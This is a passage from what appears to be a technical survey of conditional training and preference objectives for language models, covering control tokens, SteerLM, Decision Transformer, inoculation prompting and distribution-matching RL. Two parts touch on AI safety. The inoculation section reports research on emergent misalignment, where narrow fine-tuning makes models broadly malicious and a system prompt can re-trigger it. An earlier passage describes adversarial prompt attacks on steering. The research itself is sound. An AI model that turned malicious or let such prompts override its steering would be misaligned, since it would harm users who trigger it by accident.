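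SafeBeam is deterministic, so repeated requests produce the same reply, which is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a predictor. The model may still spread probability over many replies, but the search returns only one. A developer could instead draw ordinary samples and reject those with a high tag probability, which would preserve the relative odds of the replies that remain.

Castillo and colleagues extended the marks from two tokens to 844 in Mancelle-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, and in a version with 412 million. They derived the marks from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They then filtered and grouped these features to get the 844 marks. Each text segment comes with a list of some marks that are present and some that are absent. A separate part of the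 network processes the marks, and the part that generates text can use this information but cannot change it.

They then fine-tuned Mancelle-3B as an assistant on about 540 million tokens, including conversations that demonstrate steering. To test the steering, another language model searched for additions to the user's prompt that would cancel it. Mancelle-3B kept 92% or 88% of its steering strength, depending on how the researchers set the marks, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by a plain instruction, kept 26%. But Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, kept 85% after fine-tuning on the same steered conversations with the instruction in the prompt, and it steered more strongly without an attack. The difference between Mancelle-3B and the fine-tuned Pythia grew under a stronger attack using reinforcement learning, which broke the steering for 2 of 37 concepts in Mancelle-3B and 21 of 47 in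 Pythia. The smaller Mancelle also beat a model of similar size trained on the same data without the control channel, so the advantage does not come only from differences in training data.

Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating their training text nearly ten times. They repeated it partly because marking enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself.

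For safety, developers want steering that persists despite contrary context, but this persistence is not evidence that the model is a good predictor. Castillo and colleagues scored replies for the requested concept, fluency and instruction-following, none of which shows whether the model's probabilities are right. Without steering, Mancelle-3B predicts the marks for the next segment and then conditions on those with the highest and lowest predicted probabilities. A faithful predictor would sample the marks according to their probabilities. If a feature is present in 30% of continuations, always choosing the most likely marks could leave it out far too often.

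### What the marks come to mean

The model learns whatever rule the scorer applies, including its mistakes. Suppose the classifier in the referee example wrongly marks half of the criticism as bad and misses a tenth of the insults. After the good token, the model should then produce 75% praise, 22% criticism and 3% insults. This makes praise 3.3 times as common as criticism, up from 1.7 times originally. The distributions for the good and bad tokens still combine to give the correct overall distribution, so the error doesn't show up in the loss and causes harm only when someone uses the good token.

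Such errors occur in practice. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer, it rated an article about motorized sunglasses 4 on a harm scale of 0 to 5, citing self-harm and radiation. They switched to another model and used the higher of its score and a second classifier's. Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but marks more harmless text as unsafe. That may be sensible for a safety filter, but it also teaches a model trained on these labels that sensitive subjects are less common in acceptable writing than they really are.

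Even a perfect score is evidence about more than the property it measures. Suppose an AI system wrote 2% of the documents in a corpus, and 99% of its sentences pass a toxicity test, compared with 70% of human sentences. One good token raises the probability of an AI author only to about 3%, but ten raise it to about 40% if each sentence is independent evidence. This inference would be correct, but Hubinger and colleagues warn about it, and any context that points to a human author would have to outweigh the good tokens.

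MeCo gives some evidence that marks affect more than style. With no examples in the prompt, the model answered 60.9% of commonsense questions correctly when they followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when they followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Plausibly, the address changed the model's prediction of how knowledgeable the writer was. This is appropriate for a predictor, but a developer who intended to change only the tone would also have changed the accuracy.

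A model also learns what a mark means only from the text that carried it. If sentences average 25 tokens, the 2023 models were trained on about 130 million of them. A kind of sentence that occurs once in a billion would probably not have appeared, and a good token cannot make up for its absence. Hubinger and colleagues' proposal depends on conditions at least that rare. The two-token scheme also provides no way to request text better than the good text in the corpus, because the good token covers everything above the threshold.

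A mark made of meaningful parts can sometimes work even if it never appeared in training. Gao and colleagues invented the address factquizmaster.com, and adding it to the prompt improved MeCo's answers to commonsense questions by 6 percentage points, presumably because the model had learned the meaning of the words in it. A model trained with random strings in place of the addresses did just as well on the benchmarks when the prompt contained no address. But a user could not have invented a useful new string for that model, because the strings had no meaningful parts. Good benchmark results therefore do not guarantee that a model can follow a condition that was absent from its training.

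The large vocabulary in Mancelle-3B partly addresses this problem, since a user can describe a new concept as a combination of existing marks. It also reduces the need to decide before pretraining which properties will matter. Castillo and colleagues trained a converter that turns a one-sentence description into such a combination. On new concepts, the converter's combinations had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to those fitted from examples, compared with 0.03 for simple matching of descriptions. A perfect match would be 1, but 0.41 was enough for strong steering in their tests. A property that no combination of the 844 marks captures would still require further training.

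## Conditioning on attributes and scores during fine-tuning

Few developers can afford to pretrain a model just to add control tokens, but fine-tuning on labeled text takes far less data. Developers label each response with a score or a set of attributes, train the model to predict the response from the prompt and the label, and let users request the label they want. The loss is still the next-token loss, so Bayes' rule still describes the ideal result. But the model learns the distribution of the labeled responses, which is much narrower than that of a pretraining corpus.

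### Moderate and extreme scores

The best-known version of score conditioning comes from work on games and simulated robots. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a model on recorded episodes, each written as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the total reward still to come:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

The model learns to predict each action from what precedes it. The user gives it a target total reward, then subtracts each reward from that target as it arrives. A chat response usually gets a single score at the end, so the sequence is just a prompt, a score and a response.

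Requesting a score works like using the good token in pretraining. In a perfectly trained model, responses with that score keep their original probabilities relative to one another, and all other responses have zero probability.

Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of responses then starts at about 6.3, and half of that tenth scores below 6.65. Requesting a score of 6.5 therefore returns responses typical of the top tenth, and a million training responses would include about 26,000 with scores between 6.4 and 6.6. Only about 30 would score above 9. A score as high as 12 would occur about once in a trillion responses. The training data contains no such response, so the output for a requested score of 12 depends on how the network extrapolates from lower scores.

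The experiments mostly fit this account. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared their model with models that imitated the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. On eight robot-control datasets, where 100 is an expert's score, imitating the top tenth averaged 56.7 and imitating everything averaged 39.5. The published average for the score-conditioned model is 56.1, but its individual results average 54.9. On Atari games with little data, it did much better than imitating the top tenth, probably because it could also learn from the weaker episodes. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. Requesting a return above the best in the data worked on some games, such as Seaquest, but Chen, Lu and colleagues claim only that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

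A high score can also be partly luck. If half of the variation in scores is rater noise, responses that score 2 points above average are on average only 1 point better. The model also may not learn trajectory stitching, which means combining the good beginning of one episode with the good ending of another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this failure the method's central limitation. It matters less for a predictor, which should reproduce the kinds of text that exist rather than search for better ones.

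### Attribute labels for chat responses

At NVIDIA, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, used labels to train assistants as an alternative to RLHF. They chose seven attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 9: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humor, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Training has four stages:

1. Train an attribute predictor on about 49,000 conversations from Open Assistant, a public dataset with human ratings of each response.
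2. Use the predictor to label these conversations and about 349,000 others.
3. Fine-tune a base model to produce each response given the prompt and the labels.
4. Sample new responses at quality 9, score them with the predictor, and fine-tune again on the scores they received.

In the last stage, a response that was meant to be a 9 but received a 6 becomes a correct example of a 6.

Dong and colleagues tested helpfulness on 80 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. Their 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT 3.5's total, compared with 94.2% for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA trained with RLHF. Ratings based on human rankings implied a 59% win rate against ChatGPT 3.5, though the confidence intervals overlapped. SteerLM's responses were also about 60% longer, which may have helped it with both GPT-4 and the human judges. These results were strong for 2023, but the models compared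 are long out of date.

Most of the improvement came from the labels. The same base model scored 79.7% after fine-tuning on all of Open Assistant without labels, and 96.2% with human labels. As in pretraining, labels let the model learn from poor text without producing it by default. Later replacing the human labels with the predictor's raised the score from 98.1% to 102.7%, which suggests that noise in the human ratings had lowered the score.

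For these tests, Dong and colleagues set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else, including creativity, to 0. They also always took the most probable token, so the results don't show how varied the responses are. Their tests of the other settings are small. On 100 provocative prompts, raising the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 increased the average score on a toxicity classifier from 0.063 to 0.104. Asked to "Tell me a joke", the model told one with humor set to 9, but at 6 or below it said it didn't know any.

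*HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with attributes labeled from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that the original training does not explicitly make responses match the requested attributes. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several responses to a request and uses a KL loss to move the model toward the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the requested attributes. That distribution is the right target for a conditional predictor, as long as the attribute model's probabilities are calibrated. Dong and colleagues released a 13-billion-parameter SteerLM model based on Llama 2, and NVIDIA's *SteerLM 2.0* documentation explains how to train the newer version. Users request attributes in much the same way for both versions.

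Neither the labels nor the next-token loss keeps a SteerLM model close to its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) proposes conditioning on written feedback and compares this method with DPO and its own version of SteerLM. Models trained with the proposed method and DPO stayed near the supervised model, while the SteerLM version moved far away and reached a very large perplexity. That version differed from the original in several ways, so this is only weak evidence about NVIDIA's models. SteerLM's fourth training stage probably also removes some of the less likely responses, because it fine-tunes the model on responses sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step.

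### One model for many reward weightings

A developer can also condition a model on the training objective itself. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, trained summarization models on several rewards at once, such as factual consistency and summary quality. At each training step, they drew random weights $w_i$ for the rewards and a random weight $\alpha$ for the KL penalty, then updated the model to maximize

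$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\right]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

After training, a user chooses the weights and gets a model suited to those weights. Dividing the objective by $1-\alpha$ gives the usual RLHF objective with $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, so the user is in effect choosing $\beta$ for each request. For example, $\beta$ is 1 when $\alpha=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $\alpha=0.01$.

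CLP applies the weights to the model's parameters instead of its prompt. It keeps one copy of some or all parameters for each reward and averages the copies in the requested proportions, together with the reference model's parameters. When CLP copies every parameter, the maximum KL setting recovers the reference model exactly. Copying only the attention layers needs about a fifth as much extra memory, but recovers the reference model only approximately because the shared parameters have still changed.

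Wang and colleagues used T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters. They call a model steerable if changing the reward weights moves it across a wide range of trade-offs between rewards. Models that received the weights only as text in the prompt were less steerable, and at 60 million parameters the weights had almost no effect. The prompted version improved considerably at 770 million parameters, so the advantage of averaging parameters might be smaller in today's much larger models. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the attention-only version's win rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than the prompted version's and 9.5 points higher than that of Rewarded Soups, which trains a separate model on each reward and averages them afterwards.

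An example from the paper shows why training on mixed weights can help. Suppose three summaries score 1, 0 and 0.75 on one reward and 0, 1 and 0.75 on another. A model trained only on the first reward learns to write only the first summary, and a model trained only on the second reward learns to write only the second. With equal weights, the third summary is best, scoring 0.75 while the others score 0.5, but neither model writes it. Mixing the two models' output probabilities therefore cannot produce it, while a model trained on equal weights can learn to write it.

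*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts this kind of conditioning to control how much risk a model takes. None of this conditioning removes the pressure toward collapse when $\alpha$ is small, because changing the reward weights only changes which response gets most of the probability. The KL setting is more useful for prediction because it gives access to the reference distribution after training, but the reference model in these experiments was itself instruction-tuned.

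### Markers for varied text

In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) used markers to combine the variety of a base model with the reliability of an instruction-tuned one. They generated 12,000 responses to writing prompts by having the two models take turns choosing tokens. The base model chose most tokens where many continuations were plausible, and the instruction-tuned model chose the rest, including punctuation. Special tokens marked the start and end of each passage from the base model. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on this text. It learned to insert the markers itself, so a single model can switch into and out of freer writing.

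The table compares five models before and after this training. A language model rated coherence and relevance from 1 to 5 and estimated how much the plots of different stories varied. The writing score comes from a separate reward model.

| | Plot variety | Coherence | Relevance | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.55 | 3.69 → 3.55 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 4.18 → 3.82 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
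| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.42 → 0.48 | 4.54 → 3.89 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.45 → 0.50 | 3.50 → 3.47 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.47 → 0.48 | 4.45 → 4.36 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Sahu and colleagues report greater diversity without a loss of quality, but coherence and relevance fell in all five models. The markers seem to help, since fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on the same kind of text without them reduced coherence to 2.98. Human annotators judged the new Llama model's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the difference in diversity was not significant. The annotators did not agree with one another about quality.

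Sahu and colleagues also tested whether the more varied model was a better starting point for reinforcement learning on mathematics. On AMC competition problems, this training raised the modified Qwen3 8B from 42.8% to 47.8%, but the original only from 43.2% to 43.8%. On the MATH benchmark, both models gained 3.5 points, so the modified model already had its 5-point lead before reinforcement learning.

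The markers resemble CTRL's source codes because they record which model wrote each passage. But the two models together produce a distribution that differs from either model's own, so a perfect fit to this data would not give the base model's probabilities. In the main experiments, the model also determines when to switch, so the method is more a way to get varied stories than a way for the user to control them.

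### Naming an unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting labels unwanted text during training and omits the label at inference, whereas most conditional training labels good text and supplies the label at inference. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions, half with answers in Spanish and half with answers in French. On unrelated questions, the model replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then trained another copy with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before every Spanish example and no system prompt before the French ones. Without the prompt, this model never answered in Spanish and reliably used French. When they labeled the French half instead, the model reliably answered in Spanish.

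Fine-tuning on a mix of French answers and labeled Spanish answers is a direct form of conditional training. All the unlabeled answers are French, so the next-token loss trains the model to answer in French when there is no label. In another experiment, all the answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and all carried the Spanish label. This data gives no information about unlabeled prompts, yet the model still answered them in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the label makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure on the model to change its default. For example, if the label raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 95%, the loss on the choice of language falls from 4.6 nats to 0.05 before any training.

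They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this effect in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow behavior without becoming significantly worse at following instructions in general. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil. In models trained this way on insecure code, a short system prompt about code security could still bring back the broad misalignment, even though that prompt had not appeared in training. A predictor should be able to represent malicious writers when the context calls for them, but this ability is a risk in a deployed assistant because users may trigger malicious behavior by accident.

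### How far labels preserve conditioning

The main evaluations of SteerLM, CLP and CreativeInstruct measure quality, reward, diversity and whether the output changes in the requested direction. They do not measure calibration or in-context steerability in Sorensen and colleagues' sense. Chen, Lu and colleagues compared requested and achieved returns in games and robot control, which is somewhat closer to a calibration test, but they compared only the average return for each request. Tan and colleagues measured the probabilities of a few chosen responses and tested whether prompts could bring a trait back, but not whether a model could learn a new distribution from examples.

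These methods keep some text accessible that ordinary post-training suppresses. For example, a SteerLM user can ask for a poor or rude answer. But the settings cover only a small part of what context can express. Seven attributes with ten levels each allow ten million combinations, or about 23 bits, while a hundred words of description could easily carry several hundred bits. Most of these combinations also cannot have appeared in the training data, which had about 400,000 conversations.

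In the survey on religion, none of SteerLM's seven attributes distinguishes a respondent who answers "very" from one who answers "not at all". To predict a weekly churchgoer's answer, the model has to use the description in the prompt, and attribute training gives it practice at that only if the chat data happens to include such examples. Setting quality to 9 could make the prediction worse if raters preferred balanced answers to the blunt ones that many respondents would give.

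## Preference objectives that keep the spread of human preferences

Labels let a user choose among kinds of response, but they don't settle how a model should respond when raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B and 40% prefer B. Standard preference training can make the model produce A almost every time. Several research groups have proposed objectives whose optimum stays closer to a 60/40 split.

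### The regularizer that returns 60/40

A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these raters exactly scores A higher than B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A model that only maximizes reward always produces A. As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out, the same would happen with a split of 51 to 49. They therefore looked for a regularizer $R$ that makes the model reproduce the raters' proportions. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and $r_i$ its reward, the objective is

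$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i\,\bigl(r_i+R(\pi_i)\bigr)$$

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response. The model matches the raters when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $e^{r_i}$, which means that $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this gives a differential equation and its solution:

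$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\bigl[\pi R(\pi)\bigr]=-\log\pi+\text{constant},\qquad R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants add the same amount to the objective whatever the model does, so only $-\log\pi$ matters. Its average is the entropy of the model's distribution. The regularizer that returns 60/40 is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference model. The table compares it with the usual reverse-KL penalty for two reference models, one that gives A and B equal probability and one that gives A 20%.

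| Regularizer | Share of A, reference 50/50 | Share of A, reference 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse KL, $\beta=0.1$ | 98% | 94% |
| Reverse KL, $\beta=1$ | 60% | 27% |
| Entropy bonus, weight 1 | 60% | 60% |

### Preference matching on real text

The entropy bonus works for a short list of answers but fails for text. When Xiao and colleagues trained the small model OPT-1.3B with it, the model wrote unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. They describe this as a numerical problem, but the objective's optimum may itself be mostly nonsense. OPT's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. If a thousand sensible responses each score 25 points higher than any nonsense string, each is about 70 billion times as likely as any one nonsense string at the optimum, but the nonsense strings together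 still get nearly all of the probability.

Conditional preference matching, the practical version of the method, applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model's probability reaches some threshold. Below the threshold, it applies a KL penalty with a weight of 1. This keeps the model away from nonsense but creates an abrupt boundary. With a threshold of 0.1, a response just above it would end up about ten times as likely as an equally rewarded response just below it. The experiments used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, which presumably apply to single tokens, because a whole paragraph almost never has a probability that high. If so, the proof for preference matching, which concerns whole responses, does not strictly cover the method used in the experiments.

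To measure the result, they drew two responses to each test prompt and compared the model's relative probability for the two with the reward model's preference. The KL divergence between them, averaged over prompts, is the preference-matching divergence. These are the settings behind their headline improvements of 29% and 41%:

| | Preference-matching divergence | Length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy | KL from reference |
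|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 | 0.02 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 | 0.04 |

The remaining mismatch is large. A model would score 1.57 if it put all its probability on one response of each pair and the reward model gave that response only 21%. The target for OPT also understated the spread of human preferences, because Xiao and colleagues divided the rewards by $\beta = 0.1$ before matching them. This would turn a perfectly learned 60/40 split into 98/2. With $\beta=1$, the improvement on OPT was 24%.

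Responses more than doubled in length, and their entropy fell in all 18 conditional runs, although the method adds an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on responses that are already likely under the reference model. They evaluated the method with the measures in the table rather than win rates, so its effect on chat quality is unclear.

### Soft preference learning

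A reverse-KL penalty combines two terms. One is the cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is high when the model writes text that the reference model finds unlikely. The other is the entropy $H(\pi)$, which is high when the model spreads its probability widely. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each term its own weight:

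$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives standard RLHF. A larger $\alpha$ is equivalent to adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty, and the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

They also derive a version of the DPO loss with this optimum, so a developer can use the method, soft preference learning (SPL), without reinforcement learning. With an indifferent reference model and $\beta=0.1$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the share of A from 98% to 88%, and $\alpha=1$ lowers it to 60%. If the reference model gives A only 20%, the trained model produces A 57% of the time at $\alpha=1$, so the reference model still has some influence.

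This optimum is the standard one with each response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and the results normalized. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a sampling temperature for whole responses, whereas ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model answers "No" 30% of the time, "Yes, always" 35% and "Yes, sometimes" 35%. An ordinary temperature of 2 makes the choice between "Yes" and "No" more even but leaves the even split between "always" and "sometimes" unchanged, so "No" becomes the most common answer, at 40%. Applying the same temperature to whole responses raises "No" only to 32%, and it remains the least common.

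Slocum and colleagues argue that keeping responses in their original order of probability protects quality. This holds when comparing single responses, but unlikely strings can still get most of the total probability because there are so many of them. Suppose a thousand good responses share nearly all the probability, and a trillion nonsense strings share one millionth of it. At a whole-response temperature of 2, each good response is still far likelier than any nonsense string, but the nonsense strings together get 97% of the probability. This did not happen with the SPL models, probably because they were far from the exact optimum. The DPO-style loss compares only responses in the dataset, so it does little to push the probability of nonsense up.

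### What soft preference learning gains and costs

Slocum and colleagues first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures (win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, reward, and likelihood under the reference model). SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine pairings, and in six it also beat DPO with methods that discard unlikely tokens before sampling. More diversity eventually lowered the quality of SPL's responses too, but they remained mostly readable at settings far beyond those at which DPO produced nonsense.

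The harm is clearest in mathematics, where the starting point was a Mistral-7B model that had already been through SFT. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K problems for DPO and SPL with $\alpha/\beta=1.1$. The columns for 128 samples show pass@128.

| | DPO, one sample | SPL, one sample | DPO, 128 samples | SPL, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
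| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

SPL helped only on hard problems with many samples, and it lowered the score by about 10 points on easy problems with one sample. DPO with a token temperature of 1.1 reached 54.1% on hard problems at 128 samples, so changing the temperature alone achieved more than half of SPL's gain. When both methods also used min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard problems from the MATH benchmark.

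SPL also improved calibration on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and TruthfulQA. Compared with the SFT model, the DPO model was less calibrated and SPL models with higher $\alpha$ were better calibrated, with accuracy similar to DPO's. But as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, a user could also correct overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by raising the token temperature, so this result is weaker evidence for SPL than the results on longer text.

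The best settings fell well short of proportional representation. At the ratios used for mathematics, 1.1 and 1.2, the formula still turns a 60/40 split into about 97/3 when the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data makes some exaggeration of majorities useful. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the public preference set, and much of this may be random error. If everyone prefers A but 40% of the recorded votes are mistakes, a model that reproduces the 60/40 split reproduces the mistakes. Neither the reward model nor the regularizer can distinguish such errors from a real difference of opinion.

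### DPO with other divergences

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, keep a single penalty but let the developer choose its form. Their method, f-DPO, uses the family of f-divergences, which average a convex function $f$ of the ratio $u=\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ under the reference model. Reverse KL, forward KL and JS divergence all belong to this family. The method maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_f(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ through the loss

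$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\right)-\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

For reverse KL, $f'(u)=\log u+1$, which gives ordinary DPO. For forward KL, $f'(u)$ is $-1/u$, and for JS divergence it is $\log(2u/(1+u))$. The derivation requires $f'$ to be undefined at zero, which ensures that no response has zero probability at the optimum. This requirement excludes total variation and chi-squared divergence, although *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a separate method that uses chi-squared divergence to limit over-optimization.

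In the 60/40 example, with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both options equal probability, forward KL gives A 89% and reverse KL gives it 98%. JS divergence, often described as a compromise between the two, gives A more than 99%. Xiao and colleagues show that the optimum depends on the reference model under every f-divergence, so none can return 60/40 in general.

Wang and colleagues found that changing the divergence to increase diversity lowers reward. They also report that f-DPO achieved a better balance of reward and divergence than methods based on PPO. They prove that the difference in calibration error between two models cannot exceed a limit that depends on the divergence between them. A model that stays close to a well-calibrated reference therefore keeps most of that calibration, whatever the raters prefer.

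### Matching opinions instead of strings

These objectives all assign probability to strings, but a 60/40 split in preferences is usually between opinions. Suppose there are 10 ways to word opinion A and 30 ways to word opinion B, and 60% of raters prefer any wording of A to any wording of B. A model that matches these preferences exactly gives each wording of A 1.5 times the probability of each wording of B, but it expresses opinion A only a third of the time.

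Group distributional preference optimization (GDPO), which Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced in *No Preference Left Behind*, avoids this by separating the opinion from its wording. The model first generates a belief $b$, such as a level of agreement, and then a response that expresses it:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_b p(b\mid x)\,p(y\mid b,x)$$

A special token marks each belief. One part of the loss trains the probabilities of these tokens to match the group's distribution, and the other applies DPO to responses given the belief. In the example, the model would choose belief A 60% of the time, however many ways there are to word it. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that GDPO reduces to ordinary DPO when there is only one belief.

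Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on two small, old models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B. In one task, the models had to discuss survey questions with the distribution of opinions found in the United States, Pakistan or South Africa. In the other, they chose a film rating and wrote a review to match. DPO training widened the gap between the model's distribution of beliefs and the target, while GDPO steadily narrowed it. GDPO also did better than the other preference methods at producing text that expressed the chosen belief.

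The GDPO paper also reports that under DPO, the reward margin between preferred and rejected responses stayed negative for minority preferences and kept falling. Even a perfectly fitted model would have negative margins for minority preferences. If 60% of people prefer A, the margin should be +0.41 for their comparisons and −0.41 for everyone else's. The widening gap in beliefs is better evidence against DPO. GDPO's main practical drawback is that a developer needs a list of possible beliefs, a label for each response and an estimate of how common each belief is.

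### The raters' distribution and the base model's

Preference matching trains a model to match the distribution of raters' choices, whereas a predictor should keep the base model's distribution of text. The two distributions can differ even when both are accurate, because a rater may prefer an eloquent, balanced answer that hardly anyone would write. If the base model correctly predicts that 20% of people would write A, while 60% of raters prefer to read it, no model can produce A at both rates. With the KL penalty at $\beta=1$, the model would produce A 27% of the time.

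Xiao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the two targets differ greatly in practice. For pairs of sampled responses, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length is one likely reason. A response of 200 tokens is almost always far less probable than one of 100, because its probability is a product of more terms, but raters may like the two about equally. To match the raters, a model must make long responses much more likely, which may explain why the responses grew longer and the KL from the reference rose.

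These objectives also affect how much the output changes when context shifts the reference model's odds but not the rewards. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives A and B equal odds, standard RLHF needs four examples that each triple the odds of B before B becomes more likely than A. SPL with $\alpha=0.2$ makes the distribution less extreme but still needs four examples, because it halves their effect on the log-odds along with the effect of the reward. Under pure preference matching, no number of examples would help, because the optimum doesn't depend on the reference model and context can act only through the reward. GDPO could respond to context through its belief probabilities, but only if the training data showed how beliefs vary with context.

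A developer who wants a predictor that can be conditioned therefore has more reason to raise $\beta$, the weight on the reference model, than to raise $\alpha$ alone, though raising $\beta$ gives the raters less influence. Dierking and colleagues let the developer set the target by specifying how often each view should appear, instead of taking it from the raters or the base model.

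## Reinforcement learning toward an explicit target distribution

With the preference objectives above, a developer chooses a reward and a penalty, and these determine the final distribution. A developer can instead specify the target distribution first, then train the model to reduce its divergence from it. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, training samples outputs from the model and scores them, but the scores depend on how often the model already produces each kind of output. Outputs score higher when the model produces them less often than the target specifies and lower when it produces them more often, so all outputs score the same once the model matches the target.

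### The base model restricted to correct answers

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman introduced this approach, generation with distributional control, in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2021). Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, apply it to reasoning. Let $v(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ passes a test, such as a check that a proof is correct, and 0 if it fails. The target is

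$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,v(x,y)$$

where $Z$ is the share of the base model's responses that pass. This is Bayes' rule with "the response passes" as the evidence, so it is the most literal way to condition a predictor. Incorrect answers get zero probability, and correct ones keep their original odds. Of all the distributions that produce only passing responses, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. It is also, as noted earlier, the limit of the Gibbs optimum with equal rewards as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

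The same principle works for proportions. Suppose 20% of the biographies a base model writes are about women and a developer wants 50%. The distribution closest to the base model's that meets this target makes every biography of a woman 2.5 times as likely and every other biography 0.625 times as likely, so the relative odds within each group stay the same.

Multiplying a text's base probability by its test result gives the whole text a score, but the scores of all texts sum to $Z$ rather than to one. Researchers call a model defined by such scores an energy-based model. Sampling from it token by token is hard, because one can rarely tell from the first line of a proof whether the whole proof will pass. Drawing responses from the base model and discarding the failures gives exact samples, but it takes $1/Z$ attempts on average and requires running the test for every request. An ordinary language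 model trained to approximate the target needs neither repeated attempts nor a test at request time.

### Importance weights and the choice of divergence

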